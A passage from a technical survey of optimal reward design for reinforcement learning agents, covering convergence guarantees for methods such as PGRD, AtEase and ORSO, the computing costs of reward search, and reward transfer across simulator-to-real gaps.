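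This is a worst-case bound, because Hoeffding's inequality holds even when lifetimes score either 0 or 1 at random. Scores usually vary much less. If the noise is close to normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the same argument gives $(8\sigma^2/\epsilon^2)\ln(2K/\delta)$ lifetimes per reward, or about 94 for $\sigma = 0.05$. A designer can estimate $\sigma$ from a few pilot runs.

The guarantee covers only the rewards on the list. A grid with steps of 0.1 would have missed the best Hungry-Thirsty reward, and no number of repeats would have revealed this. To extend the guarantee to rewards between grid points, the designer would need to know how quickly the return can change between points. Including the objective reward on the list is a useful precaution, because the winner is then at most $\epsilon$ worse than it, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

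The guarantee also holds only for the simulator. Both $U(\hat R)$ and $U(R^*)$ are expected scores in simulated lifetimes, and simulating more lifetimes can't show how far either is from the expected score on a real machine.

### When the search writes its own candidates

Genetic programming and language models create new rewards during the search instead of starting with a finished list. The bound still applies to the rewards they test if the designer fixes the total number $K$ in advance and gives every new reward its own $N$ fresh lifetimes, because earlier scores may influence which reward comes next but don't affect the chance events in its lifetimes. Most published searches use far too few runs for the bound to be useful. With 16 rewards, one run each and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives an $\epsilon$ of 3.6, which guarantees nothing because the scale ends at 1.

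The bound also doesn't guarantee that the search will produce a good reward. If the rewards are drawn independently from an unchanging source, and a fraction $p$ of its rewards are good enough, the probability that none of $K$ draws is good enough is $(1-p)^K$. In Zhang and colleagues' full test of 96 rewards for Ant, 16 came close to the best. At that rate, a list of eight would include at least one such reward 77% of the time, and a list of 16 about 95% of the time. On a new task the designer doesn't know $p$, and it could be zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their first list may contain no effective reward. Once a search starts revising its earlier rewards, the draws are no longer independent and the formula doesn't apply.

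An evolutionary search will eventually try the best reward in a finite set if every reward keeps some minimum chance of appearing in each round. Purely random search has the same guarantee, and either can take impractically long. Population-based training in Capture the Flag did not meet the minimum-chance condition because it could never change a reward's sign, and nobody can check whether a language model meets it.

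### PGRD's convergence theorem

Write $g_\beta(\theta)$ for the long-run average of $r_{t+1}z_{t+1}$, the objective reward times the eligibility trace, for a planning agent that keeps its reward weights $\theta$ fixed. This is the approximate gradient that PGRD follows, and it is close to the true gradient of the objective return when $\beta$ is close to 1. Sorg and colleagues state that the weights converge, with probability 1, to the set of stable equilibrium points of

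$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = g_\beta(\theta) - \lambda\theta.$$

At such a point the approximate gradient balances the pull towards zero, and small disturbances die out. The theorem requires the following:

- **A fixed model.** The agent may plan with a wrong model, but the model can't change.
- **A unique stationary distribution.** For every $\theta$, the environment and the agent's internal state together must settle into a single long-run pattern, so that the long-run return doesn't depend on where the agent started.
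- **Differentiability along the path.** The agent must never reach a point where the probability of its action has no gradient with respect to the weights.
- **Shrinking steps.** The step sizes must satisfy $\sum\alpha_t = \infty$ and $\sum\alpha_t^2 < \infty$, as $\alpha_t = 1/t$ does, and $\lambda$ must be positive. The first sum lets the weights travel as far as they need to, and the second makes the noise die out.

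Sorg and colleagues write that the equilibrium will typically correspond to a local optimum. The theorem doesn't rule out a local optimum worse than the reward the agent started with, since noise in the early steps can carry the weights away from a good starting point. It also gives no rate of convergence. The return is an average over an infinite lifetime, so losses during a finite period of tuning don't affect it, though they may be the main concern for a designer with one real machine.

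The second condition also helps less when a machine can damage itself beyond repair. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, so if a few bad actions can destroy the machine, the agent will eventually take them. The long-run pattern may then be unique, but only because the machine ends up broken whichever reward the agent is given.

None of the four published experiments meets all these conditions. In the foraging worlds, Sorg and colleagues used a constant step size, set $\lambda$ to 0 and clipped the weights to between −1 and 1. In two of those worlds, the agent learned its model as it acted. Acrobot had a fixed model but a continuous state space, while the proof assumes finitely many states. The experiment with the missing walls comes closest because its model is fixed and its world is finite.

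Starting from the objective reward can also violate the differentiability condition at the first step. A planner that finds no worm within reach rates many future actions equally, and its values may have no gradient at such ties. Sorg and colleagues suggest that the condition is stronger than necessary, because related methods converge with subgradients.

The convergence theorem for PGRD requires step sizes that shrink towards zero, so the agent gradually loses the ability to adjust its reward. A constant step size falls outside the theorem but preserves this ability, which makes it better suited to a world that keeps changing.

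### AtEase's near-optimality theorem

AtEase, which tries each reward on a list in longer and longer trials, has a much stronger guarantee for a single run. The guarantee assumes that each reward has a finite *mixing time*, meaning that if the agent keeps that reward for long enough, its average objective reward comes within $\epsilon$ of the long-run value. The designer doesn't need to know how long that takes.

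Bratman and colleagues state that, under this assumption, the agent's average objective reward is within $\epsilon$ of what the best reward on the list would have achieved, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of actions this takes is polynomial in the mixing time of the agent with that best reward, in $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$, and in the size of the environment. They derive this from Talvitie and Singh's theorem. The average covers the agent's whole history, so it includes the losses from trying bad rewards.

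In the two-state example used earlier to explain biased trials, the better policy's average over a trial of $n$ steps falls short of its long-run value of 1 by about $10/n$, so its mixing time is 200 steps to come within 0.05 and 1,000 to come within 0.01. The theorem doesn't give the size of the polynomial, so a designer can't use it to work out how long a real run must last.

The mixing-time assumption fails if a trial can leave the agent in a state it can't recover from. It can also fail if the agent keeps learning, since the same reward may never settle on one average. Bratman and colleagues mention another algorithm, EEE, which doesn't need the assumption but has weaker guarantees. Their experiments used AtEase without its check on rewards that start to do badly, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the version they tested.

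If the environment is fully observable and the planner and its model stay fixed, choosing a reward for the agent in each state is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with rewards in place of actions. With finitely many states and rewards, Q-learning then converges to the best rule for choosing the reward in each state. This fits the taxi results, which were good only while the planner's model stayed fixed.

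### ORSO's regret bound

ORSO's guarantee limits *regret*, the amount by which a policy's objective return falls short of the best possible. Write $C_i$ for candidate $i$'s regret added up over all its turns of training, and $C_*$ and $n_*$ for the best candidate's total regret and number of turns. With the selection rule D3RB, Zhang and colleagues prove that after $T$ turns in all, every candidate satisfies

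$$C_i \le 6\,d_*\sqrt{n_*+1} + 5c\sqrt{(n_*+1)\ln\frac{K\ln T}{\delta}}.$$

Here $d_*$ is the larger of $C_*/\sqrt{n_*}$ and a preset minimum, and $c$ is a constant. The first term is therefore about six times the best candidate's regret, and the second accounts for noise in the scores. The result holds with high probability, provided that the errors in the score estimates stay within the margins allowed for chance.

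If the best candidate's total regret grows only like $\sqrt{n_*}$, the share of the turns given to a candidate stuck at a fixed distance below the optimum shrinks toward zero. But the bound is loose for runs of ordinary length. Suppose the best candidate has had a full training run of 100 turns and fell short of the optimum by 0.1 on average, for a total regret of 10. Ignoring noise, the bound allows any other candidate a total regret of about 60. A candidate that is always 0.5 below the optimum could therefore get about 120 turns, more than the best candidate has had.

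The proof also shows that the best candidate gets at most one turn fewer than any other. With 96 candidates and a budget of 15 full runs, or 1,500 turns, this guarantees the best one only about 15 turns, the same as an even split. D3RB did much better than that in the experiment, so the guarantee doesn't account for most of its practical advantage.

The theorem's strongest assumption is that one candidate leads throughout. After any equal number of turns, its total score must be at least as high as every other candidate's, and its average must never fall. Zhang and colleagues point out that the bound still works when this candidate starts slowly, but it can be slow only compared with the optimum, not with its rivals. The assumption excludes their own example of why greedy selection fails, in which one reward leads early and then levels off while another overtakes it. A general bound for D3RB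 doesn't need the assumption, but it depends on the square of the largest regret coefficient that the best candidate reached, so a slow start weakens this bound much more.

### Theorems for two-level methods

Theorems about two-level methods for learning agents usually promise a *stationary point*, where the gradient of the outer objective is close to zero. If $\Phi(\eta)$ is that objective for reward parameters $\eta$, the methods find an $\eta$ with

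$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\Phi(\eta)\|^2 \le \epsilon,$$

and the theorems describe how the number of samples grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. If it grows like $\epsilon^{-2}$, making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many samples. The constants are usually unknown, so a designer can't turn these rates into a budget.

A stationary point may be a local optimum or a plateau. A reward under which the agent never achieves anything can satisfy the guarantee, because small changes to the reward make no difference, as Dabney and Barto found in Hungry-Thirsty.

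Many of the proofs rely on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For an agent maximising $J(\theta)$, whose highest value is $J^*$, it requires

$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\big(J^* - J(\theta)\big)$$

for some $\mu > 0$, so that only optimal policies have a zero gradient. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a condition of this kind to obtain a rate of $\epsilon^{-3}$ for continuous states and actions. In July 2026, *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* reached $\epsilon^{-2}$ without assuming the PL condition for the outer objective. An error remains if the agent's policies can't represent the ideal one.

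In the newest result, *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) show how restrictive the PL condition is by constructing a smooth policy that gives every action positive probability but has a zero gradient at a suboptimal point. Instead of assuming PL, they penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy. A strong enough penalty gives the inner problem the curvature they need near that policy, and they prove that training stays in this region with high probability. Their method also needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples, for neural-network policies with continuous states and finitely many actions. However, the result concerns the best policy within that region, so it offers little to an agent that must move far from where it started.

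These theorems all score a reward by the best policy for it, usually with a bonus for randomness or a penalty for departing from a reference policy. This *regularisation* makes the best policy easier to find and to differentiate, but it also changes the problem. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* compares the regularised and original problems for finite states. With fixed regularisation, the number of samples needed grows as $\epsilon^{-3}$. If the regularisation shrinks to zero, so that the method solves the original problem, the number grows as $\epsilon^{-10}$, and making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller takes ten billion times as many samples. The guarantee applies to the best reward visited so far, but it doesn't identify which reward that is.

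Scoring the best policy also leaves little reason for a separate agent reward, which could then correct only for the regularisation or for limits on which policies the agent can represent. The researchers mostly intend a different use, learning a reward from human preferences while a policy adapts to it.

#### Scoring the policy that training returns

A recent theorem by Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, comes closer to the optimal reward problem. They score the policy that a finite, random training run returns, without having to assume that this policy is optimal or differentiate the agent's updates.

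Their method replaces every reward signal in training with a random one that has the same average. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.4 becomes +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. The reward parameters affect training only through these probabilities, because the sequence of random signals and other chance events fully determine the final policy. The method can therefore calculate how a change in the parameters would alter the probability of each training run, and favour changes that make good runs more likely.

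The drawback is that noise builds up over the whole run. If $\delta_\ell$ is the accuracy of the agent's training and $\epsilon$ that of the reward's gradient, the method needs about $\delta_\ell^{-6}\epsilon^{-2}$ interactions. When the two are equal, this becomes $\epsilon^{-8}$, so halving both requires 256 times as many interactions. Saxena and Aggarwal note that this is a limit of their construction and doesn't prove that no method can do better.

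The theorem covers one learning algorithm, which also has to respect a constraint such as a safety limit. Every change to the reward requires a new training run, and the simulator must be able to return to states the agent has visited. The score also leaves out what the agent earns while learning, which the optimal reward problem includes.

### Hardness of one kind of reward design

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) proves that one form of reward design is NP-hard, though this does not show that reward design is intractable in general. In this form, the designer starts with an original reward and a list of the actions allowed in each state. The designer must then find the smallest change to the reward, measured by Euclidean distance, that makes every nearly optimal deterministic policy use only allowed actions in the states it visits.

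Even an approximate answer is hard to guarantee. For $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether the smallest change costs at most $\xi$ or more than

$$\xi\sqrt{(|S|\,|A|)^{1-p}}.$$

Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a change within that factor of the optimum. The problem is hard because the number of allowed policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. If actions don't affect which state comes next, the designer can treat each state separately, which makes the problem easy.

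This theorem concerns an agent that plans almost perfectly with a correct model of the environment's dynamics, and a designer who incurs a penalty for every departure from the original reward. In the optimal reward problem, the agent is bounded and changing its reward carries no penalty in itself, so the theorem doesn't show that finding a good reward for a bounded agent is NP-hard. It matters when the designer has to keep the change small, for example because the rewards are payments.

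### The guarantees compared

In this table, "real" means a guarantee can apply to a single run without restarts, and "simulated" means the method needs restarts or copies of the agent.

| Method | Global or local | Finite or asymptotic | Simulated or real | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a fixed list | Global within the list | Finite, with a known number of lifetimes | Simulated | Independent lifetimes, bounded returns |
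| Evolutionary or language-model search | Global among the rewards tested | Finite, with enough repeats | Simulated | Fresh lifetimes for every new reward |
| PGRD | Usually local | Asymptotic | Real | Fixed model, unique stationary distribution, differentiability, shrinking steps |
| AtEase | Global within the list | Finite, polynomial | Real | Every reward's average settles |
| Q-learning over rewards | Global among rules for choosing from the list | Asymptotic | Real | Observable states, fixed planner and model |
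| ORSO with D3RB | Global within the list | Finite, but loose | Simulated | One candidate leads throughout |
| Two-level gradient methods | Stationary point only | Finite, with unknown constants | Simulated | Smoothness, and usually regularisation |

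## What finding the reward costs and when it pays

A guarantee may give the number of simulated lifetimes a search needs, but it doesn't show whether the better reward is worth that much computing. Offline search uses computing time before the agent starts work, whereas online tuning takes extra computing at every step, and the agent performs below its best until its reward improves.

### Adding up the costs

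The number of simulated steps in an offline search is

$$K \times N \times S \times L,$$

for $K$ candidate rewards, $N$ repeats of each test, $S$ combinations of agent settings and lifetimes of $L$ steps. Multiplying by the price of a simulated step gives the cost in money.

The cost of online tuning over a lifetime of $T$ steps is

$$cT + v\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(u^* - u_t\right).$$

Here $c$ is the extra computing per step, $u_t$ is the objective reward the agent can expect at step $t$, and $u^*$ is what it would earn per step if it had the tuned reward from the start. The factor $v$ converts objective reward into the same units as computing. Suppose an agent eats 0.02 worms per step at first and improves steadily to 0.10 over 5,000 steps. It eats 200 fewer worms than it would have with the tuned reward from the start, and a faster computer wouldn't reduce that loss.

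That loss is measured against an agent that already has the tuned reward. Compared with an agent that keeps the objective reward, an agent that tunes its reward online only uses more computing time, provided the tuning never makes its behaviour worse. Methods such as AtEase do make it worse for a while, because they have to try the bad candidates too.

The extra time and memory PGRD needs grow in proportion to the number of reward parameters. Sorg points out that the planner stores one number at each point of its search tree, while the gradient needs a vector with one entry per parameter. This adds little with four weights but could add a lot with a table of 324 rewards, although most entries in each vector are zero and a careful program can skip them.

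### The bill for Hungry-Thirsty

Researchers have tried three kinds of search on Hungry-Thirsty, so it is the best available task for comparing how much computation each kind needs. The grid search by Singh and colleagues covered 3,240 rewards, and each lifetime lasted 75,000 steps, so running every reward for one lifetime takes 243 million steps. The real total was higher because they averaged each score over several environments and repeated this for several learning and exploration rates. With ten environments and four combinations of these rates, for example, the total would be 9.7 billion steps.

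Dabney and Barto's gradient method needed somewhat more than 100 lifetimes, about a thirtieth as many as a single pass over the grid. They don't give the length of their training lifetimes, so the ratio of steps can only be estimated. Their plots of the finished rewards run to about 70,000 steps. If the training lifetimes were equally long, 100 of them would total 7 million steps. Simulating the lifetimes took nearly half of the running time and calculating the gradient took most of the rest, so the total work would equal about 14 million simulation steps without the gradient calculation, or about a seventeenth of the work of one pass over the grid.

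Dabney and Barto report that the gradient method runs in minutes, not hours, and say this is much faster than exhaustive search or genetic algorithms, which breed new candidates from the best earlier ones. They give no measured times for either alternative. They also describe the saving as exponential. The number of candidate rewards in a grid does grow exponentially with the number of conditions in the reward, but tests in three small worlds can't establish how the gradient method's running time would grow. A designer might also have to run the method several times from different starting rewards because of local optima.

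Niekum used genetic programming to find a better reward than the best one from the grid search, but reports progress only by generation, without the population size or running time. Readers therefore can't compare how much computation the two methods need.

Dabney and Barto also tested a fourth option that took almost no work, a handwritten reward of 1.0 for eating and −0.1 for everything else. In Hungry-Thirsty, their gradient method's reward came close to this one but didn't beat it. In the boxes world, the handwritten reward scored a total of 11,847, which the exhaustive search beat by 13% and the gradient method by 17%. A designer should try a few handwritten rewards before running a search, and judge the search by how much it improves on the best of them.

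### What a language-model search costs now

In a language-model search, $L$ is usually a full training run, and most searches test each candidate only once. Li and colleagues measure how much work a search takes by counting candidates, because training takes far longer than any other step in the loop.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the time and language-model fees for several searches that changed only the reward. The easiest task took 21 minutes and $0.99 in fees. A search for the Panda robot arm took 4.8 hours and $3.79, and one for the four-legged Go1 robot took 6.3 hours and $3.22. All the experiments together, including searches that also changed what the agent could observe, took 36.1 hours on one NVIDIA L4 graphics processor and $42.10 in fees. Training takes most of the time, but on small tasks it may not be the larger expense.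 If such a processor rents for about a dollar an hour, the training cost about $36, slightly less than the fees.

Searching for a reward takes more computing time when the reward is used to train a language model. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with each candidate reward took 40 to 50 minutes, and a search over 50 candidates took about 40 hours on one RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Candidates that needed longer training runs were not clearly better.

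Much of this work is wasted. Li and colleagues examined 684 candidate rewards from searches on seven tasks for two robot hands. Of these, 77% neither beat the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt, so the results of more than 500 training runs never reached the language model. Their method lets the language model look through the complete record, including the failures, before it writes the next batch. With the same number of candidates, the method's mean success rate on ten two-handed tasks was 29.9% higher than the average for the methods they compared it with.

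A designer can also reduce the training per candidate. EvoNav uses early stages that take little compute, and ORSO gives less training to rewards that perform worse than the others. Cutting the final check on the winner would save little training. Chang and colleagues test 80 candidates and then evaluate the winner on five random seeds, which adds only about 6% to the number of training runs.

### Weak and strong mitigation

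Most of the experiments described so far show that a better reward exists, but don't count the computing needed to find it. Bratman and colleagues call this *weak mitigation* of the agent's limitations. *Strong mitigation* is a harder test, which requires that finding the reward improve the agent more than spending the same computing on better planning.

To state this precisely, let $\theta$ stand for the planner's settings, such as its depth. A conventional agent with these settings takes time $c(\theta)$ per decision and earns an expected objective return of $U(\theta)$. An agent that also learns its reward takes longer, $c'(\theta)$, and earns $U'(\theta)$. When the designer can afford at most $\tau$ per decision, there is strong mitigation if

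$$\max_{\theta:\,c'(\theta)\le\tau} U'(\theta) \;>\; \max_{\theta:\,c(\theta)\le\tau} U(\theta).$$

Each side gets the best settings it can afford, so the conventional agent can use the time it saves to look further ahead.

In the small foraging world with 125 candidate rewards, every agent that learned its reward beat the conventional agent at a planning depth of five. But the learning agents also used more time, so this comparison shows only weak mitigation. To account for time, Bratman and colleagues varied the depth from 3 to 11 and plotted objective return against time per decision. Learning the reward with a shallow planner was better below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, while using the objective reward with a deeper planner was better above that. At depth 11, the conventional agent already acted optimally, so learning a reward could not improve its return.

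They repeated the comparison in larger worlds with planners that sample only part of the tree:

| World | The planner's model | When learning the reward won |
|---|---|---|
| Larger foraging world with pits | Correct | Below about 8 ms per decision |
| The same with dark rooms | Wrong, because it treats the dark squares as one | Below about 2 ms |
| Both of these worlds | Learned from experience | At every setting tested |
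| Taxi, with the reward chosen by state | Correct | Below about 4 ms |
| Taxi, with the reward chosen by state | Learned from experience | It performed poorly |

The millisecond figures are for 2012 computers, and the same crossovers would come sooner on a faster machine. The more useful finding is the general pattern that planning works better when the model is accurate and there is time to plan, and learning a reward is worthwhile only when decisions have to be quick.

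Exploration accounts for part of the advantage in the learned-model results, which look like the strongest case for reward learning. The rewards encouraged the agent to try actions it had neglected, which made its model accurate sooner. The conventional agent explored only by acting at random one time in ten. Bratman and colleagues didn't test a conventional agent with a fixed exploration bonus, which would have been a stronger baseline.

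#### Othello

Bratman and colleagues also ran the test on Othello, using 6-by-6 and standard 8-by-8 boards. The agent planned with UCT, searching 5 to 25 moves deep with 50 to 500 simulated paths per move. PGRD tuned a reward with one weight for each square. The opponent was a fixed UCT player that searched 20 moves deep with 100 paths.

At the largest setting, PGRD nearly doubled the time per decision. Even so, agents with learned rewards scored higher than conventional agents that used the same amount of time, because a good reward let them plan well with fewer and shorter paths. Their scores also depended less on the depth and number of paths, so a poor choice of these settings would lower their scores less.

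Learning can still take a long time when agents have equal time per decision. Each trial lasted 30,000 games, and the PGRD agents learned as they played. A full game on the standard board gives each player about 30 moves, so at a tenth of a second per move, 30,000 games would take one player about 25 hours. This result is of little use to a designer who needs a good player for the first ten games. The comparison also leaves out the work of choosing PGRD's step size, which was $10^{-7}$ in Othello.

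### The search behind an online result

Published results for online methods often depend on an offline search for the method's own settings. For PGRD in the foraging world, Sorg tried six trace settings and step sizes from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ at each of seven planning depths.

Sorg doesn't list the step sizes. If there were two for every factor of ten, there would be nine, which makes 54 combinations with the trace settings. In the first foraging experiment, each curve averages 130 trials of 5,000 steps. If every combination had that many trials, the tuning would have taken 35 million steps for each depth and about 246 million for all seven, as much simulation as one pass over the whole Hungry-Thirsty grid.

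A designer with a simulator can do the same, but could then also search for the reward in the simulator. Online tuning keeps an advantage only if a rough simulator is good enough for choosing a step size but not for choosing a reward. That seems plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

The Atari results for LIRPG have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues tried six weights for the learned bonus and four values of a setting that balances two parts of the reward network's training, then plotted the best results for each game. Even with one run per combination, 24 runs of 50 million steps come to 1.2 billion steps per game. If all 24 combinations were equally good, chance alone would put the best result about 1.9 standard deviations above the average.

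Zheng and colleagues tuned LIRPG more thoroughly than the stronger of its two baselines, A2C with a constant survival bonus. For that baseline, they tried four bonus sizes on two games and used the best one on all 15. Some of LIRPG's lead may therefore come from the extra tuning.

On the simulated robots, the survival bonus had the advantage instead, because it used the best of four sizes for each robot while LIRPG used the same settings for all five. LIRPG still beat the survival bonus on four robots and roughly matched it on the fifth. Anyone judging an online result should look for a test like this, with settings that the designer fixed before seeing the task.

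### When a search pays for itself

Bratman and colleagues note that weak mitigation can still be useful in practice if the designer uses the reward long enough to justify the effort of finding it. How long that takes depends on how much performance the designer would lose by using the alternative.

Consider an invented example. Simulation costs one unit per million steps, so one pass over the Hungry-Thirsty grid costs 243 units. An agent that tunes its reward online loses 40 units of value before the reward is good. An agent with the reward from the search loses 10 units, because the simulator isn't quite right. The total costs are then:

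| Number of agents | Offline search | Online tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 40 |
| 8 | 323 | 320 |
| 9 | 333 | 360 |
| 20 | 443 | 800 |

The search pays from the ninth agent. In general, it pays once the number of agents $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{C_{\text{search}}}{\ell_{\text{online}} - \ell_{\text{sim}}},$$

where $C_{\text{search}}$ is the cost of the search and the two losses are per agent. Here the right-hand side is $243/30 = 8.1$.

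The answer is sensitive to the difference between the losses. If simulator error loses 35 units per agent instead of 10, the search is worthwhile only from the 49th agent, and at 40 or more it never is. The size of the search matters just as much. A search that takes 14 units, the rough estimate for Dabney and Barto's method, would be worthwhile from the first agent. The calculation should also include hidden tuning. If the designer has to use 100 units on simulations to choose the online method's step size, the grid search is worthwhile from the fifth agent.

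How long each agent runs matters as well as the number of agents. Most of the loss from online tuning comes early and then stops, whereas a reward that doesn't quite suit the real world keeps causing losses for as long as the agent runs. If the 10 units in the example were a loss per year, an agent that ran for four years would lose 40, and the search would no longer have an advantage. The designer could reduce both losses by starting from the searched reward and tuning it online, but would then have to carry out both methods.

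$n$ includes only agents that can share the reward. If the learning algorithm or settings change, the old reward may no longer work well, and a new search restarts the count.

### Reusing rewards on later tasks

A single agent can also spread the work of finding a reward over many tasks. Guo, Singh and Lewis (2013), in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, studied agents that face one task after another and tune their rewards with PGRD during each. Their first world is a small maze with food at the end of one of three corridors and a shelter that breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent repairs the shelter by going to it. The objective reward gives a bonus for eating and a penalty for each step with a broken shelter, and both amounts vary from task to task.

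The agent reward adds a weighted bonus for places the agent hasn't visited recently. A positive weight sends the agent out looking for food, and a negative one keeps it near the shelter. Guo and colleagues compared four agents:

- The conventional agent plans with the objective reward of each task.
- The second agent starts each task with the objective reward and tunes the weight from there.
- The third starts each task with the weight it had at the end of the last one.
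- The fourth learns a *reward mapping*, which predicts a good starting weight from the new task's bonus and penalty. The prediction is an average of the final weights from earlier tasks, with similar tasks counting most.

The experiment used 100 sequences of 200 tasks, with average task lengths of 50, 200 and 500 steps. The agent with the reward mapping did best at every length, and the conventional agent did worst. The mapping's advantage over starting afresh shrank as tasks got longer, because PGRD then had more time to find a good weight without the mapping.

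Keeping the last task's weight helped when tasks averaged 50 steps, but did worse than starting afresh when they averaged 500. After a long task, the weight fits that task closely and can be badly wrong for the next. Reusing a reward without checking that the new task resembles the old one can therefore be worse than starting again.

Guo and colleagues also used a grid search to find the best weight for each of 100 combinations of bonus and penalty. Every best weight was either at least 0.30 or at most −0.58, so the agent should either clearly explore or clearly stay near the shelter. The mapping learned after 50 tasks had the same overall pattern, but its weights ranged only from −0.30 to 0.47 and passed smoothly through zero. Averaging over neighbouring tasks would produce this smoothing at a sharp boundary. For tasks near the boundary, the agent starts with too weak a preference either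 way, and PGRD has to correct the weight.

The mapping also passed the test for strong mitigation. Guo and colleagues varied UCT's depth and number of paths for tasks averaging 50 and 500 steps. At every amount of time per decision, the best agent used a reward mapping. Learning and using the mapping took little time compared with planning, since PGRD had already produced the weights used to train it.

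The second test was a simulated computer network in which each node decides where to send its packets. Tasks differed in their objective (how much delays, lost packets and power use mattered), in where the traffic was going, or in both. Reward mapping did best in all three cases, beating a method that keeps a library of old policies and starts each new task from a suitable one. That method came second when only the objective changed, the case its inventors had designed it for. A stored policy is tied to the traffic it was learned on, whereas a planner given a reward can still work out new routes.

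These agents had an accurate model of every task and access to the numbers that defined it. A designer whose tasks can't be described by a few such numbers would first need another way to tell which old tasks resemble the new one.

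## When the simulator or the objective is wrong

In the Hungry-Thirsty example, the search stopped being worthwhile once the loss per agent from simulator error was as large as the loss from online tuning. Online tuning needs no simulator, but the agent acts on the real machine while its reward is still poor, and the objective has to be measured live. Neither method can be used to check whether the objective is right.

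### Rewards that fit the simulator's errors

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) defines the gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality. The same definition works for rewards. Write $U_s(R)$ for the expected objective return of candidate $R$ in the simulator, $U_r(R)$ for its return on the real machine, and $G(R) = U_s(R) - U_r(R)$ for the gap. If $\hat R$ is the best candidate in the simulator and $R^\circ$ the best on the real machine, choosing $\hat R$ loses

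$$U_r(R^\circ) - U_r(\hat R) = \big[U_s(R^\circ) - U_s(\hat R)\big] + G(\hat R) - G(R^\circ) \le G(\hat R) - G(R^\circ),$$

because the bracket can't be positive. A simulator that overrates every candidate by the same amount therefore does no harm. The loss comes from overrating some candidates more than others, and a search tends to pick those. Averaging over more simulated runs removes luck from the scores but leaves this error untouched.

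Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, met an extreme case. They used Eureka to find a reward for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, and the resulting policy couldn't walk at all on the real machine. In a simulator, a policy can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search that looks only at the score favours rewards that allow this. Their method, DrEureka, changes both the reward and the simulator:

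1. GPT-4 writes and revises rewards as in Eureka, but its instructions also ask for terms that keep the robot stable and its movements smooth.
2. The policy trained with the best reward runs in simulators with altered physics. A script changes one property at a time, such as friction, and records the range in which the policy still works.
3. Within those ranges, GPT-4 chooses which properties to vary and by how much. It writes 16 such settings.
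4. A new policy trains under each setting while the physics varies at random, a technique called *domain randomization*.

The robot then had to walk along a 5-metre track at a target speed of 2 metres per second.

| Reward | Who chose the random physics | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | People | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka | No random physics | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | No random physics | 1.21 | 4.17 |
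| DrEureka | People | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, without the tested ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 settings | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 settings | 1.83 | 5.00 |

Without random physics in the simulator, Eureka's reward produced no walking on the real robot, while DrEureka's produced walking at 1.21 metres per second, so asking for safer movement seems to have made the reward usable. With the random physics that people had chosen, DrEureka's reward did hardly better than the human-written one, so most of its lead over the human design came from fitting the random physics to the reward. The average speed of 1.66 metres per second across the 16 settings is a fairer figure than the best setting's 1.83, because Ma and colleagues could identify the best setting only by testing all 16 on the robot.

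In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested rewards found by search on a four-fingered robot hand that turns objects by touch. They trained policies in a simulator with full information about the object, then trained a second set to copy them using only touch and the hand's joint readings. The second set ran on the real hand. The simulator columns below describe the fully informed policies. Each trial lasted at most 30 seconds.

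| Who wrote the reward | Turns, simulator | Seconds held, simulator | Turns, real hand | Seconds held, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.92 | 27.2 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 24.4 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 24.1 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 22.9 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

Policies trained with the three searched rewards turned objects further than the one trained with the human design, both in simulation and on the real hand. But the order of stability was reversed, so a designer who had picked the steadiest policy in simulation would have got the least steady one on the real hand. The change of sensors explains part of this, because DeepSeek's touch-only policy was already nearly as steady as the human design's when handling unfamiliar objects in simulation. Field and colleagues suspect that the simulator's rigid contacts also made fast movements look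 riskier than they are with soft, real fingertips, though they didn't test this.

A change in ranking is a better warning sign than a drop in score, and a designer can check for a change by trying several finalists on the real machine instead of only the winner. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes a check that takes less work. People steered a real robot by remote control, and the researchers computed how much reward each recorded attempt would have earned. A good reward should score a successful attempt above a failed one. Rewards that a language model wrote from a plain prompt did so about 54% of the time, little better than chance. With guidance from the paper's causal model of the task, the figure was about 96%. Like the first stage of EvoNav, this check doesn't test whether an agent could learn from the reward.

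A designer can also use real results to adjust the simulator. In *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) train the policy in simulation, run it in the real world, and then adjust the simulator's physics and reward to raise the real return. They work out which way to adjust them by differentiating the settled policy, as BARFI does. The adjusted simulator needn't predict reality more accurately, as long as policies trained in it work better. This method combines training in simulation with live tuning of the reward, but so far they have shown it only on simple examples in which the "real world" was another simulation.

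### When the world changes after the search

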